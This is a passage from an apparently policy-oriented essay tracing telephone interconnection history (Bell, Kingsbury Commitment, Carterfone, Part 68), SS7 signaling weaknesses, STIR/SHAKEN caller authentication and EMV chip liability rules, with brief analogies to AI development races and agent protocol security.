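Refusing to connect did not defeat the independents. *Network Externalities and Interconnection Incentives* (Vanberg, 2005) offers a theoretical reason: a large network becomes dominant by refusing to connect only if it already controls a bottleneck, a facility that competitors need and cannot duplicate. In most of the country, competitors could build their own exchanges and lines. New York City was closer to a bottleneck, because independents there could not get started. Mueller finds signs that lack of access to the city held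 back independents up to about 80 miles away.

Bell did better by choosing whom to connect with. From 1901 it offered connections to independents that did not compete with it directly, if they used Bell telephones and only Bell toll lines. Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, dropped the requirement to use Bell telephones. The share of independent telephones connected to Bell rose from 14 percent at the start of 1907 to 67 percent at the start of 1914.

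Each company that joined gave Bell's customers more people to call and made it harder for the remaining independents to offer something Bell lacked. In cities of 5,000 or more, the share of Bell's exchanges that faced a local rival fell from 59 percent at the start of 1907 to 37 percent in October 1913. But Bell was also buying competitors and cutting toll prices, and the financial panic of 1907 had made investors less willing to pay for second networks.

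The race to build seems to have slowed in the same years. The value of Bell's lines and equipment grew by about 17 percent a year from 1898 to 1907, then by 8 percent a year until 1912, roughly the same as in the last years of the patent monopoly. But Bell was much larger by then, and it added almost as much in dollars in the five years after 1907 ($239 million) as in the five years before ($253 million). The lower growth rate is therefore weak evidence that connection made companies less eager to build.

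### Whether connection had to mean monopoly

Vail campaigned for "universal service," by which he meant a single connected network run by a regulated monopoly. Mueller illustrates who might gain from this with an example in which two companies each charge $5 a month and merging them raises the price to $6. People who had subscribed to both save $4, while those who had subscribed to only one pay $1 more and can call everyone, whether or not they want to. Customers who feared a monopolist's prices had a further reason to prefer two companies.

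Connecting the rival companies would also have let all their customers call each other, but many independents doubted that competition could survive a connection. Operators at both companies had to cooperate on every call between the two networks, and the independents argued that firms working together so closely could fix prices or divide up the market.

In 1910 the head of Bell's Chicago company proposed connecting with independent companies in Indianapolis, Grand Rapids and two smaller cities. Bell's national managers rejected the plan because they feared that connection would keep rivals in business and reduce the pressure to merge.

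State regulators tried connection in two Wisconsin cities, with different results. In La Crosse, Bell had 1,400 subscribers and the independent company had 4,200. In a case that began in 1912, the regulators connected only the two companies' toll lines. Customers could then make Bell's long-distance calls without a Bell telephone. Despite an extra charge meant to protect Bell, they moved to the larger local network over the next four years, until Bell closed its exchange.

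In Janesville, a 1914 order covered local calls as well. The companies' market shares stabilized, although the two companies later merged. Network effects could explain the difference, because in Janesville a customer of either company could call everyone in the city. Two cities are too few to settle the question, but they suggest partial connection can tip a market toward one company when fuller connection would not.

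### The Kingsbury Commitment and the Willis-Graham Act

AT&T's purchases of competitors led to antitrust suits and added to calls for public ownership. On December 19, 1913, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury sent the US attorney general a letter that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. The company promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and let independents use its long-distance lines. President Wilson, in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), welcomed the company's offer to "adjust the business to the conditions of competition."

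Accounts differ on how strict the ban on purchases was. Mueller describes a promise to stop acquiring competing exchanges. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, the ban applied when the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, objected. The Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* describes a pledge by AT&T to sell as many lines as it acquired.

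The promise to connect was narrow. It excluded exchanges within 50 miles of each other, although about 95 percent of calls went no farther than that. An independent also had to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the usual charge. Mueller found no evidence that any sizable independent accepted these terms. Rival companies still divided the market in 1,234 cities and towns, and the letter did not require them to connect their local networks.

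The Mackinac Center, a policy institute, argues that the regulatory emphasis on connection cemented AT&T's control. The Kingsbury Commitment itself can explain little of this, because two-thirds of independent telephones were already connected to Bell at the start of 1914, and their number grew by only 4 percent over the following year.

Within three years of the letter, AT&T, the independents and government officials were arranging mergers by agreement. The Post Office ran the telephone system from August 1918 to August 1919, according to Broadband Breakfast. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let telephone companies merge without violating antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. The last competing exchanges that did not connect to each other disappeared around 1924. Some years later, Time reported that independents had about 20 percent of the country's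 20.2 million telephones but took in about 11 percent of the revenue. The independents were scattered among small towns, and AT&T had a virtual monopoly on long-distance calls.

Connecting with other networks helped Bell beat its rivals, but mergers ended the competition. Connection also did not make a monopoly inevitable. The 1982 court settlement that broke up AT&T included rules giving rival long-distance companies equal access to local networks, which opened long-distance service to competition.

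### A race that did not endanger everyone

Many telephone users gained more than they lost from the race. They got cheaper service sooner, and the main drawbacks were duplicate wires and the expense or inconvenience of having two networks. But several urban independents paid out early earnings as dividends, then discovered after four or five years that they should have kept the money to replace worn equipment. By 1906 independents in many cities had to ask for price increases of 20 to 50 percent.

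Those mistakes hurt investors and subscribers, but a failing telephone company did not endanger its rivals or the whole public. In terms of Gan's race model, a month's delay would have removed almost no shared hazard, so making every company wait would have brought little benefit. Mueller can therefore count faster expansion as an advantage of refusing to connect. If haste in AI development raises the risk of catastrophe, the same incentive to move early is a reason to favor connection.

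The incentive may also be weaker in AI. A telephone is useless if nobody else is on the network, whereas an AI model can answer questions even if it has only one user. An AI developer that refuses compatibility has to keep its early customers mainly through switching costs or software that other firms build for its model.

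## Connecting rival equipment to the telephone network

By the mid-1920s AT&T had few rival networks left, and it controlled what customers could attach to their telephone lines. Until 1968 it barred almost all equipment it did not supply, arguing that such equipment could damage the network or injure people working on it. Some of these dangers were real, but the ban also protected a second monopoly, because nearly all telephone sets came from AT&T's own manufacturer, Western Electric. US regulators eventually dealt with the dangers separately, by listing the harms a device could cause and letting any manufacturer show that its products did not cause them.

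### A ban on harmless devices

AT&T wrote the ban into its tariffs, the documents a telephone company files with regulators to set out its prices and conditions. The tariffs barred customers from attaching anything "not furnished by the telephone company" and allowed AT&T to cut off anyone who did. State regulators and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over interstate regulation in 1934, accepted the ban. They thought it was necessary because telephone equipment sends electrical signals into the network, according to *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), a ruling by the Second Circuit appeals court that recounts much of this history.

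AT&T applied the ban even to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup with no electrical parts that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. In 1948 its maker, which had sold more than 125,000 of them since 1921, complained to the FCC that AT&T was warning sellers and users against the device. The FCC dismissed the complaint seven years later. It found that the cup did no physical harm to the network, but objected that it could make the speaker's voice quieter and less clear to the person at the other end.

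In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit overturned the decision. Judge Bazelon pointed out that customers could get the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that the muffling affected nobody outside the conversation. The court held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental." Bazelon also thought it "inherently unfair" that AT&T could sell a device until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor needed the FCC's permission first.

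The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that did not injure its workers, its facilities or the public. AT&T's new tariff still prohibited direct electrical connections and any device that linked its lines to another communications system. This ruled out the Carterfone, which the Texas inventor Thomas Carter had designed to connect telephone calls to two-way radios. An operator placed an ordinary handset in its cradle, and the device carried the conversation between telephone and radio without a wire joining them.

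In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC found the Carterfone harmless and struck down AT&T's entire ban on connecting outside devices, because the ban covered harmless and harmful devices alike. AT&T had argued that it could not take responsibility for the system without controlling every part of it, and that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC answered that AT&T could still block harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards. AT&T could revise those standards as the network changed, and owners of outdated equipment would have to rebuild it or stop using it.

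### AT&T's protective device

From January 1969, AT&T let customers connect rival equipment electrically, but only through a "protective connecting arrangement," a device that AT&T supplied, installed and maintained at the customer's expense. Customers needed a data version of this device to wire their own modems to the line. A modem converts a computer's data into signals that a telephone line can carry. AT&T also reserved for itself the equipment that dialed and controlled calls, including the ordinary telephone.

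The FCC let these terms take effect without approving them, as it explained in *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968). Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who had written the Carterfone decision, dissented and warned that reforms could be "very quickly lost in the dark backrooms of practical implementation."

According to the Second Circuit's summary of AT&T's defense, the company's staff thought certifying equipment was feasible but feared antitrust claims if AT&T judged its competitors' products. They also believed that poor installation or maintenance could make good equipment dangerous, and that a protective device would guard against this.

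But the device made rival products more expensive. Higdon (1992), in *Exactly What Was Carterfone?*, recalled that the owner of an answering machine had to pay $100 for installation and $5.50 a month, or $430 over five years. In *Essential Communications Systems Inc v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company*, a distributor complained that its customers had to lease AT&T's device while New Jersey Bell's did not, even though both companies sold the same answering machine. The machine's design could hardly explain the different treatment, although the quality of installation might have.

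### The real technical risks

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The panel included executives from AT&T and its research arm, Bell Laboratories, and people from computer and office equipment companies. The academy's *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection would be harmful.

The most serious danger was to telephone workers, who handled wires with bare hands. A faulty device could put 110 volts from the household supply on a line, and the network's protectors would usually not respond. Other faults would disturb calls. If a device grounded one of a line's two wires, the sound leaking between neighboring lines rose by 20 decibels, a hundredfold in power, and the device's owner might notice nothing. A tone at the wrong frequency could imitate the network's control signals and cause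 a wrong bill or a lost call.

Signals could also be too strong. In the report's chapter *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, the panel observed that people making voice calls gained nothing by exceeding the network's limits. People sending data got fewer errors from a stronger signal, but it added noise to other people's calls. This resembles racing on a small scale. A manufacturer could have attracted customers with a more powerful modem, its competitors would have had reason to follow, and service would have worsened for everyone. A signal limit on all modems removed that advantage.

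Engineers could calculate the power limit from the design of the long-distance amplifiers, which many calls shared. If the average power on each channel rose above 0.025 milliwatts, distortion grew faster than the signals. Most channels carried sound in only one direction at a time and some were idle, so a limit of 0.05 milliwatts per user kept the long-run average at about 0.025. Signals usually lost a fifth of their power between the local exchange and the point where this limit applied, so the limit at the exchange was 0.063 milliwatts, averaged over any three seconds.

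The panel found that engineers could specify all these harms clearly enough for people with ordinary technical skills to prevent them. It judged that either AT&T's protective devices or a properly enforced certification program could protect the network, and saw no technical reason for either to hold back innovation much. It left the choice to others because the remaining questions were economic and social. AT&T later maintained that the panel had favored its device on balance, but the letter presenting the findings to the FCC did not rank either method above the other.

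### Whether the predicted harm appeared

In 1973 the national association of state regulators and 17 state commissions reported on 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment and concluded that this equipment had made telephone service worse. Five weeks later the FCC replied that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies', according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. The states were also concerned that local rates might have to rise if telephone companies lost income from equipment.

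AT&T conceded in court that it had no statistically meaningful data on harm to the network. In 1975 the FCC noted that various users had long connected competitors' equipment without a protective device, and that nobody had shown that this caused any harm. This is good evidence against requiring AT&T's device for everyone, but weaker evidence that household equipment needed no checks, because some of these users were railroads, power companies and the armed forces, which may have maintained their equipment unusually well.

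Phonemate's proposed answering machine shows why checks were useful. The FCC assumed the machine could do no damage because it ran on only four batteries, but it had a design fault that could cause harm in some conditions. AT&T agreed to supply protective circuitry for Phonemate to build into every machine, which removed the danger without a separate device on the customer's wall.

### How Part 68 worked

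The FCC adopted a registration program in October 1975. It became known as Part 68, after its place in the federal rules. As the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) recounts, the rules protected the network against four kinds of harm:

- electrical hazards to telephone company workers
- damage to telephone company equipment
- malfunction of billing equipment
- worse service for anyone except the device's user and the other person on the call

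The exception in the last item follows the reasoning in Hush-A-Phone, since customers remained free to make their own calls sound worse.

A manufacturer tested a model in its own laboratory or a hired one, then applied to the FCC for registration. The tests simulated knocks during shipping and handling, and measured properties such as signal power, electrical leakage and the balance between the two wires of a line. The FCC's *Hazardous voltage limitations*, for example, required that no conceivable failure put more than 70 volts on the telephone connection for longer than a second, apart from the voltages used for control signals.

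Once the FCC had registered a device model, telephone companies had to let customers connect it directly. The companies' own equipment had to meet the same requirements, as the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) explains. Customers could still use an unregistered device if they connected it through protective circuitry.

The FCC based the first limits largely on the telephone companies' internal standards, because few outsiders had the necessary knowledge. But AT&T no longer decided whether a competitor's equipment met them. Although the law did not require manufacturers to register their equipment, few customers would buy an unregistered telephone, because they could not plug it in. Manufacturers therefore could not reach the market sooner by skipping the safety tests, so more of them could compete without putting pressure on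 one another to drop these protections.

Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the program, and the Fourth Circuit upheld it in March 1977. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal about six months later, more than nine years after the Carterfone decision. In late March 1977, Paul Henson, the chairman of United Telecommunications, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that telephone companies own and maintain one telephone on every basic line, partly for safety reasons. The FCC rejected the proposal in August 1978.

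The delay hurt competitors. Litton, which sold telephone systems to businesses, sued AT&T for driving it out of the market during those years. A jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith to exclude competitors, and awarded Litton more than $90 million, before antitrust law tripled the amount. The Second Circuit upheld the award in 1983, though appeals judges have to read the evidence in the light most favorable to the side that won. The verdict was about AT&T's motives and conduct, so it is compatible with the Academy's finding that uncontrolled connection was dangerous.

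### Entry, prices and modems

By 2000, according to the FCC, many suppliers were selling basic telephones at very low prices, and customers could also buy modems, advanced telephones and equipment for people with disabilities. The FCC said its rules had helped. But it was assessing its own program, and electronics became much cheaper over the same years, so it is unclear how much of the fall in prices was due to the rules.

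Registration's benefit to modem users is easier to trace. Before registration, they could connect their own modem through AT&T's device or use one that exchanged sounds with a telephone handset. More than 10,000 of AT&T's devices for data were in use by January 1972, so competitors had already entered the market, but registration let their customers connect modems without the device.

Detailed government rules later became an obstacle themselves. The FCC had to go through a formal procedure to change them, and they fell behind new technology. Makers of DSL equipment, which carries high-speed data over telephone lines, needed waivers to sell it.

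The FCC therefore handed most of the work to private bodies. It first let them certify equipment as an alternative to its own registration. In December 2000 it also gave accredited standards organizations the job of writing technical criteria. According to the Federal Register's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001), a private council publishes the criteria, and the FCC chose two industry associations, TIA and ATIS, to sponsor the council. A manufacturer can now obtain a private certificate or declare that its product complies, based on tests by its own laboratory or an independent one. The general principles remain in the FCC's rules.

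The FCC would probably not have allowed manufacturers to approve their own products if registered equipment had been causing serious trouble. But this evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show whether the equipment was never very dangerous or the tests kept dangerous models off the market. At public meetings in 1999, manufacturers and telephone companies agreed that the network still needed protection and that few, if any, technical requirements were unnecessary.

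Private certification came after competitors had gained expertise and seats on the standards bodies. Where established telephone companies kept control, written standards could instead help keep competitors out. In the 1980s the National Bureau of Standards, a US government agency, reported that European telephone administrations, mostly government monopolies, used standards and certification to keep out American equipment.

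### What made the harms testable

All four harms reached the network through the same pair of wires, so a laboratory could measure a device's output there without knowing much about how it worked inside. Engineers also knew how the network would respond, so they could express the risk of overload as a figure in milliwatts. Two telephones of the same model behaved much alike, so the FCC could learn something about thousands of them from a test of one. The main gap was in installation and maintenance, which a laboratory test of a new device could not cover.

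The FCC also kept the task manageable by leaving many harms out of Part 68. The rules protected the network and its workers from electrical faults, but did not cover harm that people did to others over a working connection. For example, a modem that met every limit could still help someone break into a computer at the other end of the line.

Many of the harms that worry AI developers are of a kind that Part 68 did not cover. An AI model's behavior depends on its instructions and the tools it can use, and a laboratory cannot test every combination. No measurement at the point of connection would show whether a model's advice could help someone build a weapon. Part 68's approach works better for harms that must pass through a defined interface, such as an AI assistant reading a phone's messages without permission.

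If nobody can write a reliable test, a regulator cannot settle an incumbent's safety objection the way the FCC did. It can still require the incumbent to name the harm it fears and to meet the same conditions as its rivals, but someone will have to judge whether a rival is safe enough, and the incumbent has a commercial interest in the answer.

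## Weak security in shared telephone signaling

Part 68 protected the telephone network from devices that customers plugged into it, but it did not cover the messages that telephone companies send one another. For decades, operators have exchanged many of these messages through an interface standard with almost no security. By 2018, most European operators had added only basic protection.

### What SS7 does

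When someone calls a customer of another operator, the two networks must exchange messages to set up the call. When a traveler switches on a phone abroad, the foreign network checks with the home network which services the customer may use, and the home network records where to send calls and texts. Second- and third-generation mobile networks exchange these messages using Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), a set of protocols that dates from 1975, according to *Signalling Security in Telecom SS7/Diameter/5G* (2018), a study by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

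SS7 does not encrypt messages or verify who sent them. GSMA's *SS7*, an article from the mobile operators' trade association, explains that the protocol's designers worked when states owned the networks and tightly controlled access. An operator could assume that any message came from another telephone company with a legitimate reason to send it, so checking every sender would have added expense for little benefit.

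Those conditions ended when governments opened telephone markets to competition. By 2018 there were more than 2,000 mobile operators worldwide, and other businesses, such as location services, also wanted access to SS7. Some operators leased SS7 addresses to third parties whose systems they did not control. ENISA reported that outsiders could easily buy access and described the result as a "Wild West."

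Someone who misuses this access may be able to track a phone, intercept calls and texts, commit billing fraud or cut off a customer's service. The German operator O2 confirmed that criminals had drained some customers' bank accounts after using SS7 to intercept the one-time codes that banks send by text. Customers can do little to protect themselves, because the weakness is inside the operators' networks.

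These harms are also harder to test for than the electrical faults Part 68 covered, because a harmful SS7 message may be identical to one the network needs to work.

### Why neither operator upgrades

ENISA surveyed 39 European operators in 2017, and 90 percent of them rated the threat as medium or high. Most had basic defenses, with 87 percent using a system that hides sensitive customer details when texts arrive from other networks and 72 percent filtering some messages. But only 28 percent had a signaling firewall, which inspects messages more thoroughly. Three-quarters of the operators said cost and complexity prevented them from adopting advanced protection.

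Each operator pays for its own defenses, but others receive much of the benefit. Screening the messages that leave its network protects other operators' customers, and stopping criminals from intercepting a bank's codes mainly saves money for the bank and its customers. Subscribers can't easily tell which operator is more secure, so spending more on security may not attract more of them.

Suppose an upgrade costs operators A and B $10 million each. Each upgrade saves $6 million for the operator that pays for it and $7 million for the other. The table gives each operator's net gain, with A's first.

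| | B upgrades | B does not upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| A upgrades | $3 million, $3 million | −$4 million, $7 million |
| A does not upgrade | $7 million, −$4 million | $0, $0 |

If B upgrades, A gains $7 million by doing nothing but only $3 million by upgrading too. If B does not upgrade, A loses $4 million by upgrading alone. A is therefore better off doing nothing either way, and so is B. Neither upgrades, although each would gain $3 million if both did.

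A could threaten to disconnect B, but A's customers would then be unable to call B's customers or use B's network when they traveled. Suppose this costs A $20 million in lost business. Even if disconnection protected A as well as an upgrade by B would, A would end up losing $17 million instead of $4 million, so B would have good reason to doubt the threat. ENISA thought it highly improbable that operators would stop opening their networks to partners, because their business depends on this access. Some had set up secure links with a few partners, but ENISA did not think this could work for all of them.

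A regulator could change the outcome by fining any operator that did not upgrade. In this example, a fine of more than $4 million would make upgrading the better choice whatever the other operator did. Making the less secure party pay for fraud, as payment card networks do, can have a similar effect.

The example assumes that both operators would gain if both upgraded, which the survey did not establish. Three-quarters of the operators reported fewer than ten incidents a year, including 13 percent that reported none, so some may have had good reason to spend little. However, only 69 percent regularly monitored their signaling traffic, and an operator that does not look for attacks will miss many of them. EU telecom security law at the time covered interruptions to service, so it often did not require operators to report an interception.

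Drawbacks that each operator would bear alone also discouraged upgrades. A firewall may block genuine messages and leave the operator liable for the consequences. It also protects roaming customers less, because SS7 has no reliable way to check that a message about a phone's new location is genuine. A third of the operators mentioned legal obstacles, including privacy rules that may limit how they store and analyze messages. These problems come from adding security to a system already in use, and a standard that verified senders from the start would have avoided some of them.

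Fourth-generation networks replaced SS7 with a protocol called Diameter, which ENISA considered only slightly better because it relied on the same trust between operators. The *Technical report on SS7 vulnerabilities and mitigation measures* from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, cited the ENISA survey as evidence that mobile operators "have not really addressed" the problem.

In March 2024, the FCC asked American carriers about their defenses. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T replied that their firewalls worked and that the government did not need to audit them. Kevin Briggs, a telecom security expert at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, disagreed and described reports of people's phones being tracked in the United States. Without an audit, customers and regulators have little basis for deciding who is right.

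### How American carriers sign calls

Caller ID had a similar weakness. Carriers usually passed on whatever number came with a call, so a scammer could display a bank's number or one from the recipient's town. This practice, called spoofing, made it easier to deceive people with robocalls, automated calls that often play a recorded message.

Engineers developed a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN to make spoofing harder. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, describes how it works:

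1. The caller's carrier obtains a digital certificate from an approved authority, which confirms that the carrier is what it claims to be.
2. When a customer makes a call, the carrier attaches a digitally signed record of the calling number, the carrier's name and a grade of A, B or C.
3. The recipient's carrier uses a public key to check the signature. It can then consider the grade when deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

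An A means the carrier knows its customer and has established that the customer may use the number. A B means the carrier knows the customer but has not confirmed that the customer may use the number. A carrier gives a C when it can confirm neither, often because the call came from another network. Even a call with an A may be fraudulent, since a scammer can rent a real number.

In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress directed the FCC to make carriers adopt these standards on the parts of their networks that use internet protocol (IP), the technology that carries internet traffic. The general deadline was June 30, 2021. Carriers with 100,000 or fewer lines got two more years. The FCC later shortened this to one year for small carriers without their own network facilities, which it considered a likely source of illegal robocalls. The Act also gave older, non-IP equipment an extension with no fixed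 end date.

That extension affects carriers that have upgraded as well as those that have not. The signature travels in an IP message, so a call loses it on reaching an older network, which often uses SS7. If each call crosses four networks, and each network independently has a 10 percent chance of using older equipment, about a third of calls will lose their original signature. The person receiving such a call gets no benefit from that signature, whereas in the two-operator example, A's upgrade would still benefit both operators if B were exempt.

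### What the mandate achieved

The mandate worked best among the largest carriers. TNS (2025), a company that sells robocall protection, found that carriers signed and verified 84 percent of the calls between seven leading providers in the first half of 2025.

The overall share of signed calls was much lower. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, measures the share of calls that still have a signature when they reach the hundreds of carriers that use its products. That share fell from 49 percent in October 2024 to 38 percent in September 2025, and the FCC suggested in May 2026 that the problem might be worsening. But by August 2026, more than five years after the deadline, the share had risen to 54.8 percent, the highest so far, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

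Counting companies gives a different result. In September 2021, just after the deadline, 17 percent of providers had fully adopted the technology, according to Public News Service (2021). By September 2025 the share was 44 percent, down from 47 percent a year earlier, according to research by the consumer group PIRG that CBS News reported. These percentages count a small reseller the same as Verizon. They may also understate compliance with the law, because resellers that don't control the necessary equipment have no duty to install the technology.

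Some calls are unsigned because they cross older equipment, but it is hard to know how many are routed that way on purpose. Carriers often choose the cheapest route, which may cross an older network. Trade groups told the FCC that scammers deliberately choose such routes to remove signatures. In 2020 the FCC declined to stop certain carriers from sending calls over older networks when an IP route was available, because it did not want to interfere while adoption was just beginning. In May 2026 it proposed a ban on intentionally choosing an older network over an available IP route, and proposed that carriers block most unsigned calls that reach them directly over IP.

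Signatures carry some useful information. In August 2026, TransNexus identified 1.6 percent of calls graded A as robocalls, compared with 7.8 percent of calls graded C. But dishonest or careless carriers can also give high grades. The ten carriers whose signed calls included the largest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71 percent of all the calls they signed.

Carriers earn money from the calls they handle, including illegal ones, and the FCC believes this deters some of them from checking the companies they do business with. ZipDX, a conferencing company that analyzes robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls in its data. The FCC's robocall database listed more than 10,000 providers in April 2026. If the ZipDX data are representative, cutting off a few carriers could do more good than persuading thousands of small ones to sign their calls.

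The number of robocalls Americans receive has not fallen decisively. The monthly average dropped below 4 billion between October 2025 and January 2026, for the first time since April 2022 (ConsumerAffairs, *Robocalls fell sharply in January, but billions still reached U.S. consumers*, 2026), but Americans received just over 4.25 billion in June 2026 (YouMail, *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June*, 2026). Murray, Tracy and Mela (2025) found in *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* that spam robocalls had reached a six-year high, and Gephardt (2026) reported in *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines* that complaints about unwanted calls rose by about 26 percent nationally in 2025.

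These totals are an imperfect test of STIR/SHAKEN, which can make false numbers easier to detect but can't stop unwanted calls from real numbers. There might also have been more robocalls without it. The signing figures are better evidence of the mandate's effects. The mandate got large carriers to add a safeguard to a system already in use and gave investigators a signed record of where many calls came from. It did not make caller ID reliable across the whole network, because the law left older equipment in place and the FCC let carriers assign the grades even when they could profit from false ones.

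### Low security without a race

Security can stay weak even when operators are not racing each other. In the two-operator example, neither operator gains by finishing first or takes customers from the other. Security stays low because each operator considers only part of the harm it could prevent. The same problem remains in Gan's race model when labs gain nothing by arriving early.

Wide adoption made the problem harder to fix. As more operators adopted SS7, each had more to lose by leaving it or by refusing messages from insecure partners. This locked them in to the standard, even though no single supplier controlled it. AT&T could revise the technical standards for equipment on its own network, but nobody has that authority over the thousands of operators in different countries that use SS7.

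The signaling system's designers could hardly have foreseen in 1975 that strangers would one day buy access to it. They could have left room for a later version that verified senders, but operators would still have had to agree on a date after which they would all reject unverified messages. Operators can agree on such a date more easily while a standard has few users, which is a reason to settle the security of agent protocols before most AI systems depend on them.

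## Payment cards: shared rules that assign the cost of fraud

Payment card networks, like the SS7 telephone network, connect thousands of firms that depend on one another's security. But a card network can make each firm accept liability for fraud as a condition of joining. From October 2015, most American merchants without chip readers had to pay for fraud committed with counterfeit copies of chip cards, which banks had usually covered. Most stores then installed chip readers, although the effect on fraud was smaller than the networks' figures suggest.

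### How a card payment works

When a customer pays in a store, the merchant's terminal sends a request to the merchant's bank, which forwards it through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks the account and sends its answer back by the same route. It later pays the merchant's bank the purchase amount minus an interchange fee that it keeps, and the merchant's bank pays the merchant.

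Because all these firms use common message formats, the two banks need no contract or technical link with each other. A new bank's card works at every merchant on the network from the day the bank issues it. A store needs only one terminal to take cards from thousands of competing banks, whereas a business in 1900 might have rented two telephones to reach a whole city. Customers can carry several cards or change banks without losing access to any store. Banks therefore compete mainly in the market and have little need to race to sign up merchants.

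The network also writes the rules that its members accept by contract. Visa's rulebook (2024) covers how banks issue cards, how merchants accept them and who is liable for losses. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) describes how networks enforce liability through chargebacks. A cardholder reports a payment as fraudulent, and the issuing bank decides whether the rules make the merchant responsible. If they do, the merchant's processor takes the money from the merchant's account and returns it to the issuer. The merchant can dispute the decision, and neither side has to file a lawsuit.

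### Chip cards and the liability shift

A magnetic stripe provides the same data for every payment, so a criminal who copies the data can make a working counterfeit card. A chip generates a new code for each payment, which makes a copied code almost useless. The chip standard is called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.

The chip protects a payment only if the bank has put one in the card and the merchant has a terminal that reads it. American networks did not order either side to upgrade. They announced in 2011 and 2012 that the following rules would apply to counterfeit cards from October 1, 2015:

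| | Bank issued a chip card | Bank issued a card without a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant has a working chip terminal | Bank pays | Bank pays |
| Merchant has no chip terminal | Merchant pays | Bank pays |

These rules gave banks a reason to adopt chips before merchants did. A bank that issued chip cards would lose less to counterfeiting at merchants with chip terminals and could pass the loss to merchants without them. A merchant gained nothing from a chip terminal until its customers had chip cards, but after that, a merchant without one paid for every counterfeit it failed to stop. In the telephone example, by contrast, neither operator gained enough from its own upgrade to justify the cost.

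Suppose a chip terminal costs a store $400 a year, including installation and certification. Hayashi and colleagues found that in the first year of the new rules, fraud cost merchants a little over 9 cents per $100 of purchases made with the stripe, but only about 0.02 cents per $100 when both sides used the chip. If those averages apply, two stores would face these annual costs:

| In-person card sales | Fraud losses without a chip terminal | Fraud losses and terminal cost with one |
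|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $900 | $402 |
| $200,000 | $180 | About $400 |

The terminal is worth buying for the larger store but not for the smaller one, because the break-even point is about $445,000 in sales. Before the shift, the bank would have covered the loss from counterfeits, so neither store would have had much reason to spend $400. The new rule also removed an advantage of neglecting security. If the larger store's competitor doesn't upgrade, it saves $400 but loses $900 to fraud, so it can't use the savings to undercut the store that upgraded.

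As other merchants install chip terminals, criminals have fewer places to use counterfeit cards, so fraud at the smaller store may rise. If it triples, the store's annual loss rises to $540 and the terminal becomes worth buying. Hayashi and colleagues saw signs of fraud shifting in this way at gas stations, where fraud chargebacks rose even though the liability rules there had not changed. Unlike a telephone operator's upgrade, which gives other operators a reason to wait, one store's upgrade can therefore push other stores to upgrade sooner.

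Gas stations had a later deadline because their equipment was more expensive and took longer to convert. According to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*, the networks moved that deadline from 2017 to 2020.

### Adoption and fraud after October 2015

The rules coincided with a rapid move to chip cards. The number of American merchant locations that accepted them rose from 392,000 at the start of the migration to more than 3.5 million by March 2019, or about 75 percent of storefronts, according to Visa data reported by PYMNTS. Hayashi (2025) reports in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* that the chip's share of in-person payments grew from under 5 percent in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards.

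Evidence on fraud is more mixed. Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) covers only merchants with chip terminals, so its figure leaves out counterfeiting that moved to other stores. PYMNTS's *Visa Finds Counterfeit Fraud Is Down 52 Percent* reports that, early in the migration, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 52 percent at chip-enabled merchants but by only 14 percent across all merchants.

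Hayashi's figures for debit cards include both kinds of merchant. The table combines these figures with an update from the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. It separates networks that traditionally checked signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, from networks that grew out of cash machines and traditionally ask for a PIN, such as Star and Pulse.

| Fraud per $100 of in-person debit spending | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
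|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, Visa-type networks | 9.0 cents | 9.1 cents | 8.0 cents |
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 cents | 1.7 cents | 2.2 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, Visa-type networks | 1.6 cents | 4.5 cents | 4.8 cents |

On the Visa-type networks, counterfeiting fell to 6.6 cents in 2017 and then returned to its old level, even though most payments used the chip by then. Hayashi suggests that one cause may be skimming, where criminals hide a device in a card reader to copy the stripe. They can put the copied data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and a chip terminal may then read the stripe instead. Keeping the stripe let old cards and terminals work during the migration, but it also left in place the weakness the chip was supposed to remove.

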